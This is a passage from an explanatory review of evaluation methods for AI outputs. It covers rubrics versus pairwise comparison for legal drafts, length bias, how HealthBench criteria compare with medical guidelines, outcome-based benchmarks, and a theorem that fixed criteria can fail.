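| Average rank correlation with the intended order | .908 | .150 |
| Single comparisons in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first two rows look so different because the rank correlation pools many judgments. Each pair of levels in a task had about 17 comparisons. If the errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time when each comparison is right 67% of the time, but only 63% of the time when each is right 54% of the time. Pairwise comparison was much better at recovering the order from a large group, but a single lawyer's preference still differed from the intended order a third of the time.

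The rubrics did poorly partly because most criteria did not separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared the points for each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons between levels were ties. The criteria may have missed qualities such as persuasive force and strategic judgment, or they may just have been poor. *Agreement Without Alignment* reports that another group of researchers raised agreement with human labels on *JudgmentBench* by removing the criteria that judges could not apply consistently, which suggests that at least some of the weakness came from the particular criteria.

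#### How the quality levels were made

Yang and colleagues set the intended order by telling the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth, precision and nuance, so the order is not an independent measure of quality. All six rose or fell together, which makes it easier to choose the better document as a whole. With real drafts, one is often worded more carefully while the other has deeper analysis. Pairwise comparison had a similar advantage in an additional test with such mixed drafts, but all the judges were models.

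Length also indicated which answer was meant to be better, because that answer was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 lawyers compare 300 pairs again after replacing the weaker answer with a version longer than the excellent one. The rate at which the lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

They estimated the effect of length by assuming that it helped the excellent answer before the change as much as it hurt it afterwards. This attributes half of the fall, 13.3 percentage points, to length in the original comparison, or about two-thirds of the excellent answer's 20.3-point advantage over chance. By this estimate, lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer 57% of the time without the effect of length. This is not far above the rubrics' 54%, though the figures come from different sets of comparisons and length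 can also raise rubric scores. The effect of length is not necessarily all bias, since longer answers may also contain more useful analysis.

#### Preferences without reasons

A preference for one draft over another does not tell the writer what to fix, and the preferred draft may still be unfit to send to a client. Nagl adds that a ranking does not give an answer a grade that is independent of the other answers. Yang and colleagues also think rubrics are still useful when someone needs to know why an answer scored well or badly.

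Combining the methods could keep some of the advantages of both. On four American law exams, comparing answers in pairs with the professor's rubric worked about as well as scoring them with the rubric. Nagl also suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points for overall quality and requiring graders to give a written reason for awarding them. This would let a grader reward an unexpected but sound solution while limiting the effect of personal taste, though how well it would work in practice is still unknown.

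### Criteria can be wrong or out of date

Experts can agree on a mistaken criterion. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), which argues that medical AI neglects the real results of treatment, compares the physicians' criteria in HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines and similar documents. It sets aside 150 of the 1,135 criteria because they concern matters such as formatting, leaving 985 about clinical facts or decisions.

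| Comparison with the guideline | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline does not mention the point | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 |
| The guideline reports a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |

Guidelines supported 89% of the clinical criteria, according to a check done mostly by Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Kaul and Khurshid inspected its work by hand and, allowing for errors, put the share at about 86%.

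When a physician and a guideline disagree, either could be wrong, since the physician may know of newer evidence. Even so, 28 doubtful criteria could matter, because the benchmark has only about two criteria per conversation and one mistaken criterion can determine much of a conversation's score.

Kaul and Khurshid worry more about the high share of criteria that guidelines support, since large studies have found that doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time. They suspect that physicians who write criteria fall back on published guidance and leave out much of their own expertise. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a share of written criteria and the other a share of actual care, and some departures from guidelines are mistakes. But the concern is reasonable, because guidelines describe general standards and a good doctor sometimes has to depart from them.

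One example is an 87-year-old woman with heart disease and swollen feet. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, one of her heart drugs. She was taking furosemide to reduce the swelling, but it worsened her low potassium. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem, lowered the furosemide dose, and successfully treated both her heart condition and the swelling. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, followed the guidelines for heart failure and recommended more furosemide. A rubric based on the same guidelines could have rewarded that advice.

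Drug labels can mislead automatic checks that rely on them. In a published case, the drug ivacaftor resolved a patient's inflammation of the pancreas, a use its label does not cover. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a test question and ran two label-based checks, both of which accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. When the model also received the case report, it chose the right answer, so the error came from relying on the label.

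Kaul and Khurshid chose these individual cases to make their point, so the cases don't show how often guidelines or labels are misleading. A rubric can handle some exceptions with a criterion such as "considers whether a current drug is causing the symptom". Criteria need regular review because they can become outdated. Nagl recommends numbering each version of a rubric and, when a criterion changes, regrading every answer on that criterion.

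#### Measuring the results of treatment

Kaul and Khurshid argue that benchmarks should test models against what happened to patients. One method is to have a model predict the result of a completed randomized trial, such as which of two drugs prevents more deaths. Such a test could reveal that a widely accepted criterion rewards poor treatment, which a panel of physicians who accept that criterion would miss. Among 4,609 published clinical evaluations of language models, Kaul and Khurshid found only 16 reusable benchmarks on treatment that used real outcomes, and none of those used randomized trials.

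Outcomes have limits too, because trials measure average effects, often in patients who differ from those in an ordinary clinic. Kaul and Khurshid reply that a trial's design can help predict its bias, and that data on individual patients can show how effects vary between groups. They would still rely on people to judge qualities such as empathy.

One patient's recovery is also weak evidence that the medical advice was good, because the patient might have recovered anyway. Outcomes are even weaker evidence in law. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences. Outcomes are therefore more useful for checking whether a medical criterion deserves its points than for grading a single piece of work.

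### A proof that every fixed set can fail

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a more general limit. Take any finite set of criteria, and let *c*₁ to *c*ₙ be an answer's scores on them. Then there is some true standard of quality, *R*, that has no correlation with any weighted sum of the form:

α₁*c*₁ + α₂*c*₂ + … + αₙ*c*ₙ + β

The weights α and the constant β can be any numbers. The best prediction of *R* is then always its average, so the criteria are useless for that standard.

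Suppose either of two drugs would treat a patient, but combining them is dangerous. A rubric has one criterion for each drug, and four kinds of answer are equally common: those that recommend neither drug, only the first, only the second, or both.

| Answer recommends | Drug A criterion | Drug B criterion | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drug B only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
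| Both drugs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the answers that recommend drug A are good, and so are half of those that don't. The same is true of drug B. Neither criterion is correlated with quality, so no weighted sum of them is either. No choice of weights can give a lower average squared error than the .25 that comes from guessing .5 for every answer.

The general proof works the same way. Two criteria and a constant can reproduce only three independent patterns of scores, but four kinds of answer allow four, and *R* is the one left over. In practice, possible answers far outnumber criteria, so some pattern is always left over.

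But the failure in the example is easy to repair. A third criterion, "recommends exactly one of the two drugs", matches the true standard perfectly. A gate that fails any answer recommending both drugs would also help, because the theorem covers only weighted sums. With more varied answers, the three criteria would fail to predict some other standard, though perhaps one that no doctor holds.

The theorem shows that, given a rubric, there is a standard on which it fails. It does not rule out an auditor writing a rubric that matches a particular profession's standard. Gupta and colleagues say their results explain how fixed criteria can fail but do not refute the performance of such criteria in complex real settings. Chen and colleagues go further when they cite the work as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex reward functions. The standard in the drug example is not complex,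 and two criteria fail on it only because they omit the interaction.

Gupta and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a model should write new criteria for each question. New criteria can help when questions differ, but the theorem still applies. If a model writes ten criteria for every question, each answer still gets ten scores, and some standard exists that no weighted sum of those scores can predict.

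Auditors therefore need to test whether a particular rubric fails at its task. For the kidney rubric, an auditor could ask clinicians who have not seen it to rank 20 reports by how much they would rely on each one. The auditor would then compare their ranking with the rubric's and ask the clinicians to explain the largest differences. If they ranked a report low because it ignored the patient's long-term dialysis, for example, the rubric needs a criterion for dialysis.
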